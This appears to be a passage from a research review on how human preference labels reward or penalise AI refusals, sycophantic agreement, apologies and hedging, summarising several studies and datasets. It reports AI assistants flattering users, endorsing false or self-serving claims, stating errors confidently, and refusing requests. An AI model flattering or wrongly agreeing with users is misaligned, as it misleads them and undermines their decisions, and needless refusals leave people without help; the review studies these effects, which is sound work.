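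The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs its input from a few active components, then represents the difference using about 4 of 32 features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the feature's values well enough.

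Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to the preference label:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, z measures how much more answer A shows the feature than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in length. Fitting the regression to the labels gives α, β and γ. Movva and colleagues then report how much the predicted win rate differs between answers that show the feature more than their competitor and answers that show it less, with length held constant.

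In the Arena data, refusing the user's request lowered the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature. This number isn't directly comparable with Pasch's penalties, which measure refusals against normal answers. It also combines ethical and technical refusals, so it can't show whether the gap between them has lasted.

Voters still disliked refusals in newer data. Pasch's paper appeared in January 2025, so its votes concern models from 2024 or earlier. Movva and colleagues used two later Arena releases, 100K and 140K, with models ranging from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). When they corrected the rankings for votes against refusing unsafe requests, several of the newer, higher-ranked models fell in the rankings, which suggests that these models refuse less often.

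Some models claimed that they could generate images, while others said that they couldn't. Claiming the ability lowered an answer's win rate by 3 points, so admitting the limitation didn't hurt an answer. Saying "I can't" may do little harm when the competing answer promises something the model can't do.

Movva and colleagues also read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. Typically one model had declined a toxic request, often a sexual one, and the other had written what the user asked for. Voters almost always chose the answer that complied. The researchers regard these votes as mistakes and tested what happens when developers reverse such labels before training.

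Some of these voters were probably voting for the content rather than against the refusal. Movva and colleagues found that avoiding sexual descriptions lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. The effect did not change when they removed every pair in which either model had explicitly refused, so resentment of refusals can't explain it.

### Who made the request and what the rater had to judge

Movva and colleagues found nearly the opposite in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset from 2022, where engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing them lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. The comparison is inexact because the Arena feature covers refusals of all kinds. HH-RLHF workers also disliked some unhelpful answers, and expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question lowered the win rate by 14 points as well.

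The way Anthropic collected the data probably explains much of the contrast. Many of the violent and illegal requests must have come from the separate task in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers, which Anthropic then counted as the worse ones. A worker who asks for robbery instructions only to test the assistant loses nothing when it refuses. Chatbot Arena's visitors ask for what they like and vote by their own standards, and a visitor who wants an explicit story goes without it when the assistant refuses.

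Other datasets also suggest that the task matters. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where raters followed safety guidelines, fulfilling a harmful request lowered the win rate by 34 points. In PRISM, where annotators held conversations about values and contested topics such as abortion and religion, declining to express an opinion on a controversial topic lowered the win rate by 14 points, and asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8. The annotators apparently wanted the assistant to discuss the topic without taking sides too firmly, and they could reasonably count a refusal to engage as a failure to do the task.

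HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF don't show the same resentment, which suggests that raters don't resent every assistant that refuses. They may resent a refusal only when they want what they are refused. That would fit Strawson's account, since someone with nothing at stake has less reason to take a refusal personally. Comparing these datasets can't settle the matter, because they also differ in their requests, models and raters. The method also explains HH-RLHF poorly. Its 32 features achieve only 30% of the improvement over chance that a reward model trained on the same labels does, compared with 93% for Arena.

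Users also decide which requests to send. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, a London School of Economics paper, included this decision in a discrete choice model of LMArena data, which estimates from people's choices how much they value different aspects of the options. They found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky requests. They also found that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could strengthen the proprietary models' position.

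In this economic explanation of the votes, a refusal is a poor product for someone who wanted an answer. The explanation also points to a problem with treating votes on refusals as the opinion of users in general. People who send risky requests vote on most refusals of those requests, and they are presumably the users who least want an assistant to refuse.

### Experiments on the wording of refusals

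In an experiment, researchers can keep the request the same and change only the refusal. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States each rate eight answers that GPT-4o had written in advance. Before each answer, participants read a question and a motive for asking it. For example, someone requesting classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted coffee-table book or looking for jokes to use against a particular group. Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

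Participants liked full answers best and bare refusals such as "I can't answer that" least. Refusals that gave a reason or offered a related topic did somewhat better. After full answers, participants preferred partial compliance, in which the assistant gives general information, leaves out the useful details and never says that it is refusing. Partial compliance reduced positive ratings less than half as much as a bare refusal did. This could be due to merit, because partial compliance tells the user more, or to attitude, because it hides the refusal.

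The comparison between bare and explained refusals is more useful here, because neither helps with the task. Giving a reason improved the ratings, most clearly for transparency. Participants may have blamed the assistant less when it gave a reason, as the Path Model predicts, or they may just have valued knowing why they didn't get an answer. The larger effect on transparency suggests that valuing the explanation accounts for at least part of the improvement.

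Zheng and colleagues also tested whether people mind a refusal less when it is warranted, by assigning some participants an innocent motive and others a malicious one for the same question. Overall, the motive made almost no difference, but in a further analysis, participants with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those with an innocent one. This second result contradicts the Path Model and is hard to reconcile with Pasch's finding that voters were more lenient about flagged prompts. However, the participants were only playing a role, and the researchers couldn't check whether they kept the assigned motive in mind while rating.

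The same study had five reward models and GPT-4o score the different kinds of answers. They often gave partial compliance the lowest score, and several ranked bare refusals first when the request had a malicious motive. So these reward models had not simply learned the participants' dislike of bare refusals. Their training data may have included safety labels from raters asked to judge harm, as in PKU-SafeRLHF.

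Refusals can also offend by what they imply about the user. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) analysed 3,200 requests and answers and found that most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame for the missing answer onto the user. Zappavigna's linguistic study of how chatbots refuse unsafe requests, *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'* (2025), found that refusals tend to open apologetically and then moralise. People who dislike being accused or lectured are not necessarily biased.

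Some users react to a chatbot's attitude. In *Polite But Boring?*, participants used words such as "snarky" and "rude" about chatbots that challenged their choices. One participant objected only to the manner of the suggestions, saying, "Offering better choices is one thing, offering them with that attitude was new." Others saw chatbots as tools and wanted a more factual style. These comments don't show how often such reactions change a rating.

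A refusal can be very unpopular even when it doesn't moralise. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people in the United States to each rate 18 answers to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers in October 2025, some true and some deliberately false. Four of the five groups also saw refusals, and in two of those groups the refusals said only that the AI was unable to answer.

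These bare refusals averaged about 1.2 on a five-point satisfaction scale, close to the lowest possible rating. Participants were more satisfied with false answers, even though they rated them as less accurate than the true ones. None of the bare refusals expressed disapproval, yet ethical refusals could hardly have scored lower. Being left without an answer can therefore lower ratings as much as resentment might.

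In the other two groups, each refusal came with a brief reason, such as not having found enough relevant information. When the AI refused 2 of the 18 questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused 4, the increase was smaller, from 1.24 to 1.41, and not statistically significant. The reason did almost nothing to answer the question, so some of the improvement may have come from participants being more forgiving. They may have found the excuse less believable the more often they read it, especially since a chatbot should be able to answer many of the questions.

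Nahar and colleagues also found that refusals did not lower the ratings of the other answers. Participants who had seen four refusals were about as satisfied with the true and false answers as participants who had seen none. But the participants had not chosen the questions, so they had less reason to stay annoyed about a refusal than someone who needed an answer.

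## Flattery and agreement

Raters can vote for an answer because it pleases them, just as they can vote against a refusal that annoys them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the harmful version of this, in which the assistant agrees with or flatters users when it should correct them or add a qualification. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering.

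Suppose a user describes a row with a flatmate and claims the flatmate leaves dirty dishes in the sink out of spite. The assistant could praise the user ("You're obviously a considerate person"), agree with the claim ("Yes, it's deliberate") or acknowledge the user's feelings, which researchers call emotional validation ("That sounds exhausting"). A rater comparing responses could prefer any of these, but for different reasons.

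Praise invites a reactive attitude because it expresses good will toward the user, which is what gratitude responds to in Strawson's account. It adds no information about the dishes, so a vote won by the compliment alone would be an attitude effect. Agreement is different, because a rater who believes the flatmate is spiteful will think the agreeing answer is correct. If the rater is wrong about the flatmate, the label contains an ordinary mistake, which gratitude need not have caused. Validation is harder to classify. A rater may warm to an assistant that sympathises, but sympathy may also be part of what they wanted when they brought up the row.

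Studies of preference labels have focused on agreement and validation. None appears to have isolated praise as Fogg and Nass did in the 1990s, when they gave people compliments unrelated to their work. Researchers could do this by adding a compliment to one of two otherwise identical answers.

### Agreement with the user's beliefs

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for what raters had rewarded in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or more concise. Each feature φ was +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were alike. A regression then estimated a weight α for each feature:

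P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

The Bayesian regression started from the assumption that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, then adjusted the weights to fit the labels. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the preferences in data that had not been used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, predicted about 72%, so the regression's 23 features were enough to nearly match the much larger model's accuracy.

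Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of whether a response was preferred, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The result held when the researchers left out a sixth of the data at a time or removed one of the other features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some of these checks. Truthful answers also did better, other things being equal.

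HH-RLHF workers wrote their own requests, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs usually matched the rater's. However, GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", which combines different kinds of agreement. An answer that suggests a vegetarian restaurant to a vegetarian matches a preference and is a better answer. The analysis also didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong. It included truthfulness as a separate feature, but an answer can both be truthful and agree with the user.

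In one experiment in the same paper, agreement could win votes without any gratitude. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as that carrots improve night vision, and had a model write two kinds of answer to a user who believed them. One agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

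These workers were judging answers written for somebody else, so they had no personal reason to thank the assistant for agreeing. Those who chose the falsehood presumably either already believed it or found the answer persuasive. The agreeing answers were very persuasive because the researchers had picked each one as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 also scored these answers, and it gave the agreeing answer a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, though for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Bare corrections may score lower partly because they contain so little.

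### How often the user was right

To find out whether raters reward unwarranted agreement, researchers need to know whether the user was right. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked this in the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets. Community Alignment, designed to study differences in values, has annotators from five countries choose among four answers.

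A language model acted as the grader. It identified the claims that users had made and labelled each one as, for example, valid, invalid (the evidence refutes it), contested or unverifiable. It then placed each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeability: strong challenge (0), soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission of a relevant concern, implicit validation and explicit validation (6). The main measure is a margin:

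margin = P(preferred answer is more agreeable) − P(preferred answer is less agreeable)

If raters ignored agreeability, the margin would be about zero. Pairs with equal scores count toward neither probability.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
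| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. This preference is much weaker than the dislike of refusals that Pasch found among Arena voters.

Much of the preference for agreement was also justified, because a reward model should learn to agree with true statements. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the margin was +14.5 in HH-RLHF, +14.2 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment.

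Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted how often answers failed to challenge a claim they should have challenged. Preferred answers failed in this way more often than rejected ones, but by only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. In Chatbot Arena, voters' dislike of unjustified contradiction was therefore about twice as strong as their liking for unjustified agreement. Users who are wrongly contradicted may well feel insulted, but voters could also have rejected these answers because they were wrong.

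These results are strong evidence against the simple explanation that human feedback teaches assistants to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement, but they depend on the language model that graded the answers. Two other language models graded many of the same pairs and also found small positive margins in all three datasets. But when judging which answer was more agreeable, or whether neither was, any two graders gave the same verdict on only 54% to 61% of individual pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If their errors were random, they would pull the measured margins toward zero, so the real preference could be somewhat stronger.

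### Sympathy and a gentle manner

An answer might please a user in ways other than agreeing with a claim. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image that a person tries to maintain in front of others. They define social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much, either by affirming the user or by avoiding any challenge. Their method for measuring it, ELEPHANT, uses a language model to check answers for particular behaviours.

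They applied four of these checks to the preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The requests came from PRISM (946), LMSYS-Chat-1M (359), and UltraFeedback (99). UltraFeedback is a dataset of AI feedback, so not all of the preferences were human.

Preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language, such as hedges and suggestions in place of instructions. They were no more likely to recommend indirect action (ways of coping that leave the situation unchanged) or to accept the user's framing, for example by giving tips on becoming fearless to someone who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding. Raters seem to have favoured a gentler manner but showed no preference for answers that accepted the user's assumptions.

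Perhaps almost every answer accepted the framing, leaving raters little to choose between. On a separate set of advice questions, language models accepted the framing 90% of the time, compared with 60% for humans. But the models used indirect language nearly as often (87%), and its use did differ between preferred and rejected answers.

The result for validation is the most relevant to gratitude, but it doesn't show that raters were grateful. The study compared average scores, and an answer that opened with sympathy may also have given better advice. *FIGS* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate sycophancy without penalising empathy, points out that the validation score counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings as sycophancy, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. In one of the paper's tests, the score flagged both correct and flattering replies.

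The revised version of *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that validation can comfort some people and mislead others. In one of its examples, a 32-year-old mother asks how to be more confident when making friends. A chatbot begins by assuring her that her feelings are normal, and the researchers describe this affirmation as helpful. A rater who preferred that answer would not necessarily have been biased.

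An answer can also express sympathy while telling users they are wrong. In an example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months and a tenant's daughter has developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to ruin the landlord's ratings from several accounts. The sycophantic answer expresses sympathy and treats the reviews as a public service. The better answer is equally sympathetic, but explains that posting from several accounts is faking reviews and suggests one honest review with documentation. A rater who wanted sympathy would find it in both answers, so only their judgement of the plan would distinguish them.

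### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

People most want others to agree with them in personal conflicts, where an outsider may see faults that they don't. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with ELEPHANT's, reports three preregistered experiments on such conflicts with 2,405 people in the United States.

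In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to affirm participants' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and another version not to affirm them.

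The table shows how much higher the ratings were, in points on a seven-point scale, when the reply took the participant's side.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
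| Intention to return | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | 2.07 | 1.55 | 1.03 |

Participants rated the quality of the agreeable replies about 9% to 15% higher, and the effects have 95% confidence intervals of 0.30 to 0.97, 0.56 to 1.25, and 0.27 to 0.66. Those who read the agreeable replies were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship in the three experiments. If the ratings are supposed to show which advice serves people well, they ranked the replies in the wrong order, at least in the imagined conflicts. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have deserved the support.

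Participants may have rated the agreeable replies higher because they enjoyed the support or because they thought the replies were correct. The last row of the table favours the second explanation. The replies changed people's opinion of their own conduct more than they changed the quality ratings, and people who have become convinced they were right will naturally think well of advice that agrees with them. Participants often described the sycophantic systems as "objective", "fair" or "honest". These are mistaken judgements of merit, which a person can make without feeling grateful. But people may also find a verdict more convincing because they like it, and the experiments can't rule that out.

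In the first experiment, half of the participants received their reply in a warm, human style and the other half in a neutral, machine-like one. The warm style had no significant effect on rated quality, which is some further evidence that participants were not rewarding the chatbot for friendliness. This result is in some tension with the ELEPHANT finding that preferred answers were more validating. However, validating answers in preference data may also differ from their competitors in other ways, whereas here the researchers varied the style separately from the verdict.

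In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants rated its quality 0.64 points higher than the others did, and their trust in its writer's integrity 1.09 points higher. The text was identical, so the difference must come from what participants thought or felt about the source. An effect like this would cancel out in a comparison between two AI answers.

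All three experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. Without a neutral condition, the difference in ratings could come from resentment at being told off as well as from pleasure at being supported. Each participant rated a single reply or conversation rather than choosing between two, so the ratings don't translate directly into win rates. A person who sees the critical and supportive replies side by side might notice what the supportive one leaves out.

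Chatbot Arena users vote between two answers, and in the same kind of situation they strongly prefer agreement. The next table gives the margins Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for different kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
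| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Arena voters preferred agreement most strongly on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where it was least warranted. The margin there was +23.4, higher than for valid factual claims. This margin doesn't show how many voters chose an answer that endorsed the claim. It counts any difference on the seven-step scale, so a vote for a tactful correction over a blunt one raises it as much as a vote for outright endorsement. Some of these voters may have accepted that they were wrong and only wanted to be told more kindly.

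The groups of claims may also be small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported every group with more than 100 comparisons, and a group near that minimum would have a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 13 points. With that margin, the Arena figure would still be clearly positive, but the true Community Alignment figure, reported as −2.3, could easily be zero. It is safer to say that Community Alignment's annotators showed no preference for agreement on these claims than that they penalized it.

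### Who is asked to judge

How the datasets were collected may explain this contrast. Visitors to Chatbot Arena who ask about a quarrel may well be asking about their own, so an answer that finds them at fault would be unpleasant to read. HH-RLHF's workers wrote requests as a paid task and may have invented the quarrel. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators judged answers with values more explicitly in mind. If this explanation is right, people reward unwarranted support when they are the ones receiving it, much as they may resent a refusal only when they wanted what was refused.

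The results for high-stakes claims fit this account. Wrongly agreeing with such a claim could do serious harm, for instance to someone's health or finances. From low to high stakes, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. A visitor who really has a medical problem may badly want reassurance, while a worker who made the problem up doesn't need it and can prefer the sterner answer. This is only one possible reading, because the grader judged the stakes from the text and couldn't tell which problems were real.

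The margin also varied with users' attitude to criticism. The grader rated users as less open to disagreement if they sounded defensive, treated the matter as settled or signalled that they wanted support. Chatbot Arena had the largest share of these users. When their claims were valid, the margin in that dataset was +21.8, compared with +13.4 for users who invited criticism. When users who invited criticism made an invalid claim, the margin was −3.5, so people who asked for correction may have slightly preferred to get it.

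Resentment at being contradicted could explain a stronger preference for agreement among defensive users. The labels would look the same if these users had said that a decision was final and asked only for help carrying it out, since they could then reasonably consider a challenge to the decision irrelevant.

The setting may not be the whole explanation, since the datasets also differ in other ways. Answers in Community Alignment were equally agreeable in 70% of comparisons, which gave annotators fewer chances to reward agreement. Its users' claims were also more often about themselves (37% of conversations, against 10% in Chatbot Arena). Language doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the margin was only +0.7 in the English part of Community Alignment.

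Community Alignment's annotators in the United States favoured more agreeable answers by 10.1 points when the user had made an invalid factual claim, but favoured less agreeable answers by 14.2 points when users had made contested claims about themselves. This may be because raters notice other people's inflated self-descriptions more easily than factual errors.

To isolate the effect of the setting, researchers could show the same pairs of answers to the person who had the quarrel and to people who weren't involved. If only the person involved preferred the supportive answer, the merits of the answers couldn't explain the difference. But that person might be relying on facts about the quarrel that the others didn't know, so the researchers would need to give everyone the same account of it.

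### Agreement learned before preference training

Even where labels favour agreement, they may not be the main reason that assistants agree so much. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers published the versions saved after each stage of training. The tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or protected the user's desired self-image in the ways that ELEPHANT measures.

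After fine-tuning on example answers but before preference training, the models were on average already about as sycophantic as they were at the end of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only 4 of the 9 combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

The researchers also looked for agreement in the preference data itself. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished answers agreeing with the user from answers disagreeing, and measured how far along it each training example lay. In all three model families, preferred answers lay further toward agreement than rejected ones, which matches the positive margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found by a different method. But the fine-tuning examples lay about as far toward agreement as the preference data, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them.

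Human raters may still be partly responsible. Leading commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so some of the agreement that Yang and colleagues found before preference training may have come from people's votes on other companies' assistants.

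## Apologies, admitted limits and hedging

When an assistant gives a bad answer or none at all, its wording may soften the user's reaction. Suppose a user asks when a museum closes. If the assistant gives the wrong time and the user complains, it may begin its next answer with an apology ("I'm sorry, I misread the timetable"). If it can't look up opening hours, it may say so ("I don't have access to live information"), and if it is unsure, it may hedge ("I think it closes at five"). If the user then asks how to hide inside until the guards leave, it may reply, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," which is worded as an apology even though the assistant has made no mistake.

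Apologies, admitted limits and hedges could each make a rater blame the assistant less or more. An apology shows that the assistant takes the user's complaint seriously, but also confirms that it was at fault. In the Path Model, admitting an inability removes most of the blame for an unintentional failure, if the rater believes the admission. A hedge warns the user that the answer may be wrong, but can also sound evasive. "I'm sorry, but" may soften a refusal, or sound insincere to someone who thinks the refusal is unjustified.

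### Apologies after a mistake

*Who's Sorry Now* tested chatbot apologies with choices much like those in preference data. Its 162 participants read conversations in which a user called Alice caught a chatbot making a mistake. The chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking, invented a research reference, or suggested nursing and teaching after Alice said she liked problem-solving and teamwork. Participants then chose between two replies that made the same correction but apologised differently. A rote apology was only "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added a cause, such as a missed time-zone difference, and an empathic one acknowledged the trouble the mistake might have caused.

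Overall, participants preferred explanatory apologies and liked rote ones least, but the order depended on the mistake. Explanatory apologies did best for the wrong booking time. For the biased career advice, participants preferred the empathic apology to the other two. For the invented reference, no difference was statistically significant.

The correction was always the same, so these preferences must come from the apologies, but they aren't necessarily attitude effects. About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, which can help a user decide when to trust the chatbot. But among people who rejected explanatory apologies, 12% complained that they made excuses or shifted blame.

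The empathic apology is a better test of attitude because it contains little that Alice could use. The most common reasons people gave for choosing it were that it acknowledged the effect of the error (26%) and that it sounded sincere and warm (25%). Only about 1% mentioned competence. People who attributed less agency to chatbots, including less ability to understand feelings, were more likely to choose it. So people can apparently value sympathetic words from a chatbot without believing that it sympathises.

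The experiment had no version without an apology, so it can't show whether apologising helps at all, but *Who's Sorry Now* summarises earlier research on this. People found robots that apologised more likable and were more willing to use them again, while robots that also offered a plan to fix the error seemed more capable. This suggests that an apology alone mainly makes a robot seem warmer, and that adding a remedy improves ratings of its performance. However, in another study, apologies that took full blame and conveyed empathy improved ratings of intelligence as well as likability, compared with insincere ones.

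Another study in that summary found that an apology with an acknowledgement and an explanation built more trust than compensation alone, although compensation could produce more immediate satisfaction. Users usually press a thumb button right after reading an answer, so their ratings may depend more on whether the assistant fixed the problem than on how well it apologised.

Much of this research measures trust rather than the quality of answers. *AI Apology* (2024), a critical review of the field, cites work on whether explanations and expressions of regret repair trust between people and artificial teammates. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, describe a planned experiment in which a simulated warehouse robot makes a minor or serious error and then apologises, either humorously or in a standard way. They expect humour to help after minor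 errors but to lose its advantage, or even do harm, after serious ones. Every participant will receive an apology, so the experiment won't measure the effect of apologising itself.

Each conversation in *Who's Sorry Now* contained only one mistake, which the chatbot then corrected, so the study can't show whether a second or third apology would still work. Nahar and colleagues' study of refusals gives some reason for doubt, since brief excuses raised satisfaction much less when participants saw four refusals than when they saw two. An apology also normally implies an intention to do better, so repeating the mistake may make the apology seem empty.

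Users can lose trust in a chatbot without resenting it. One participant in *Who's Sorry Now* wrote, "I wouldn't be angry at the chatbot because it's one mistake," but said they would probably stop using it because they expected it to make another. On average, participants slightly disagreed both that they would be angry and that they would not use the chatbot again, with mean scores between 3.3 and 3.7 on a seven-point scale. If apologies improve ratings, they may do so partly by persuading people that the next answer will be better.

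### Why counting apologies misleads

The win rate of answers containing "sorry" in preference data would not show how raters respond to apologies, because the word is a standard part of refusals and raters often vote against refusals for other reasons. In the Arena examples that Movva and colleagues give of votes against refusing, one losing answer begins "I apologize, but I don't feel comfortable" and another "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request". In HH-RLHF, their method put apologies, refusals and pleasantries into a single feature, so its effect of −3 points doesn't measure the effect of apologies alone.

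An invented example shows how misleading the count could be. Suppose 1,000 answers contain "sorry", of which 800 are refusals that win 15% of their comparisons and 200 are corrections of earlier mistakes that win 50%. Together they win 22%. Suppose also that the refusals would have won only 12% without the apology. The apology raised their win rate by 3 percentage points, but anyone who compared the overall 22% with a typical win rate of about 50% would conclude that apologising sharply lowers an answer's chance of winning.

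When a user complains about a real mistake, both candidate answers will often apologise. Raters then cannot show whether they prefer an apology.

Researchers need to compare the same refusal or error with and without an apology. For refusals that begin "I'm sorry, but", they could delete those words and have separate groups of raters compare each version with the same competing answer. For errors, they could show raters the same conversation and correction, and vary only the apology. No study of a preference dataset appears to have done either.

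### Hedging and confidence

The evidence on hedging is more direct. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, for expressions of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure". These appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones, so a text containing one was rejected about 53% of the time, a small disadvantage. One of the four datasets was synthetic, so some of the preferences may not have come from people.

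Raters didn't reward added confidence either. Expressions of strong certainty appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of preferred ones, so texts containing them lost about 52% of the time. Plain texts did best. In pairwise comparisons, hedged texts were 9% less likely to win than plain ones and 8% less likely to win than emphatically certain ones.

Raters may have good reason to dislike hedges. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw hard questions about capital cities with only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They chose to rely on the AI about 90% of the time whether the opening was plain ("It's") or confident ("I'm certain it's"), and to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged. A hedged answer leaves the user with more work, so a rater can prefer the plain one without feeling anything about the assistant.

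A hedge is useful when the answer is likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having people answer 50 questions with an AI's help and telling them after each one whether they had been right to rely on the AI. When the AI hedged its wrong answers and stated its correct ones confidently, participants made the right decision 97% of the time.

A second group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Even on questions where the AI's confidence was reliable, this group averaged only 86%. A third group saw five correct answers that the AI had hedged needlessly, and later reached 98%. With only 25 people per group, the exact figures are uncertain, but confident errors seem to have done more lasting damage than needless hedging. Raters who mark down hedges may therefore be encouraging confident errors.

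Raters can also mistake confidence for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected answers from language models told to write cautiously and uncertainly, told to write authoritatively and persuasively, or given no such instructions. Different groups of crowdworkers rated each answer's quality, rated its assertiveness and marked its errors. Quality and assertiveness were strongly correlated, at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. This could partly be because better answers sound more assertive, so the researchers also checked a sample for errors themselves.

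Crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers misjudged the quality of the answers, but their impression of the speaker may have caused these mistakes, since people often judge someone's trustworthiness and intelligence by how they speak.

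This experiment also shows how easy it is to confuse hedging with refusing, since telling the models to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main analysis of errors, but reached much the same conclusions with refusals included. Studies of existing datasets often can't separate the two. For example, the 14-point penalty that Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF covers answers that deflect the question as well as answers that express uncertainty.

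People also prefer definite answers from other people. In the human-written Reddit answers that Movva and colleagues analysed, being definitive raised the win rate by 8 points. Some of the dislike of hedging in AI answers probably comes from this general preference for clear replies.

Reward models show a similar preference. Zhou and colleagues had one of them score short answer openings. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) comes closer to the matched comparison that is missing for apologies. In one test, the researchers attached a high or a low confidence score to the same answer, and all the reward models they tested tended to favour the version with the high score. Answer quality can't explain the difference, because the versions were otherwise identical, but the experiment doesn't show whether human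 raters would make the same choice.

### Admitting a limit

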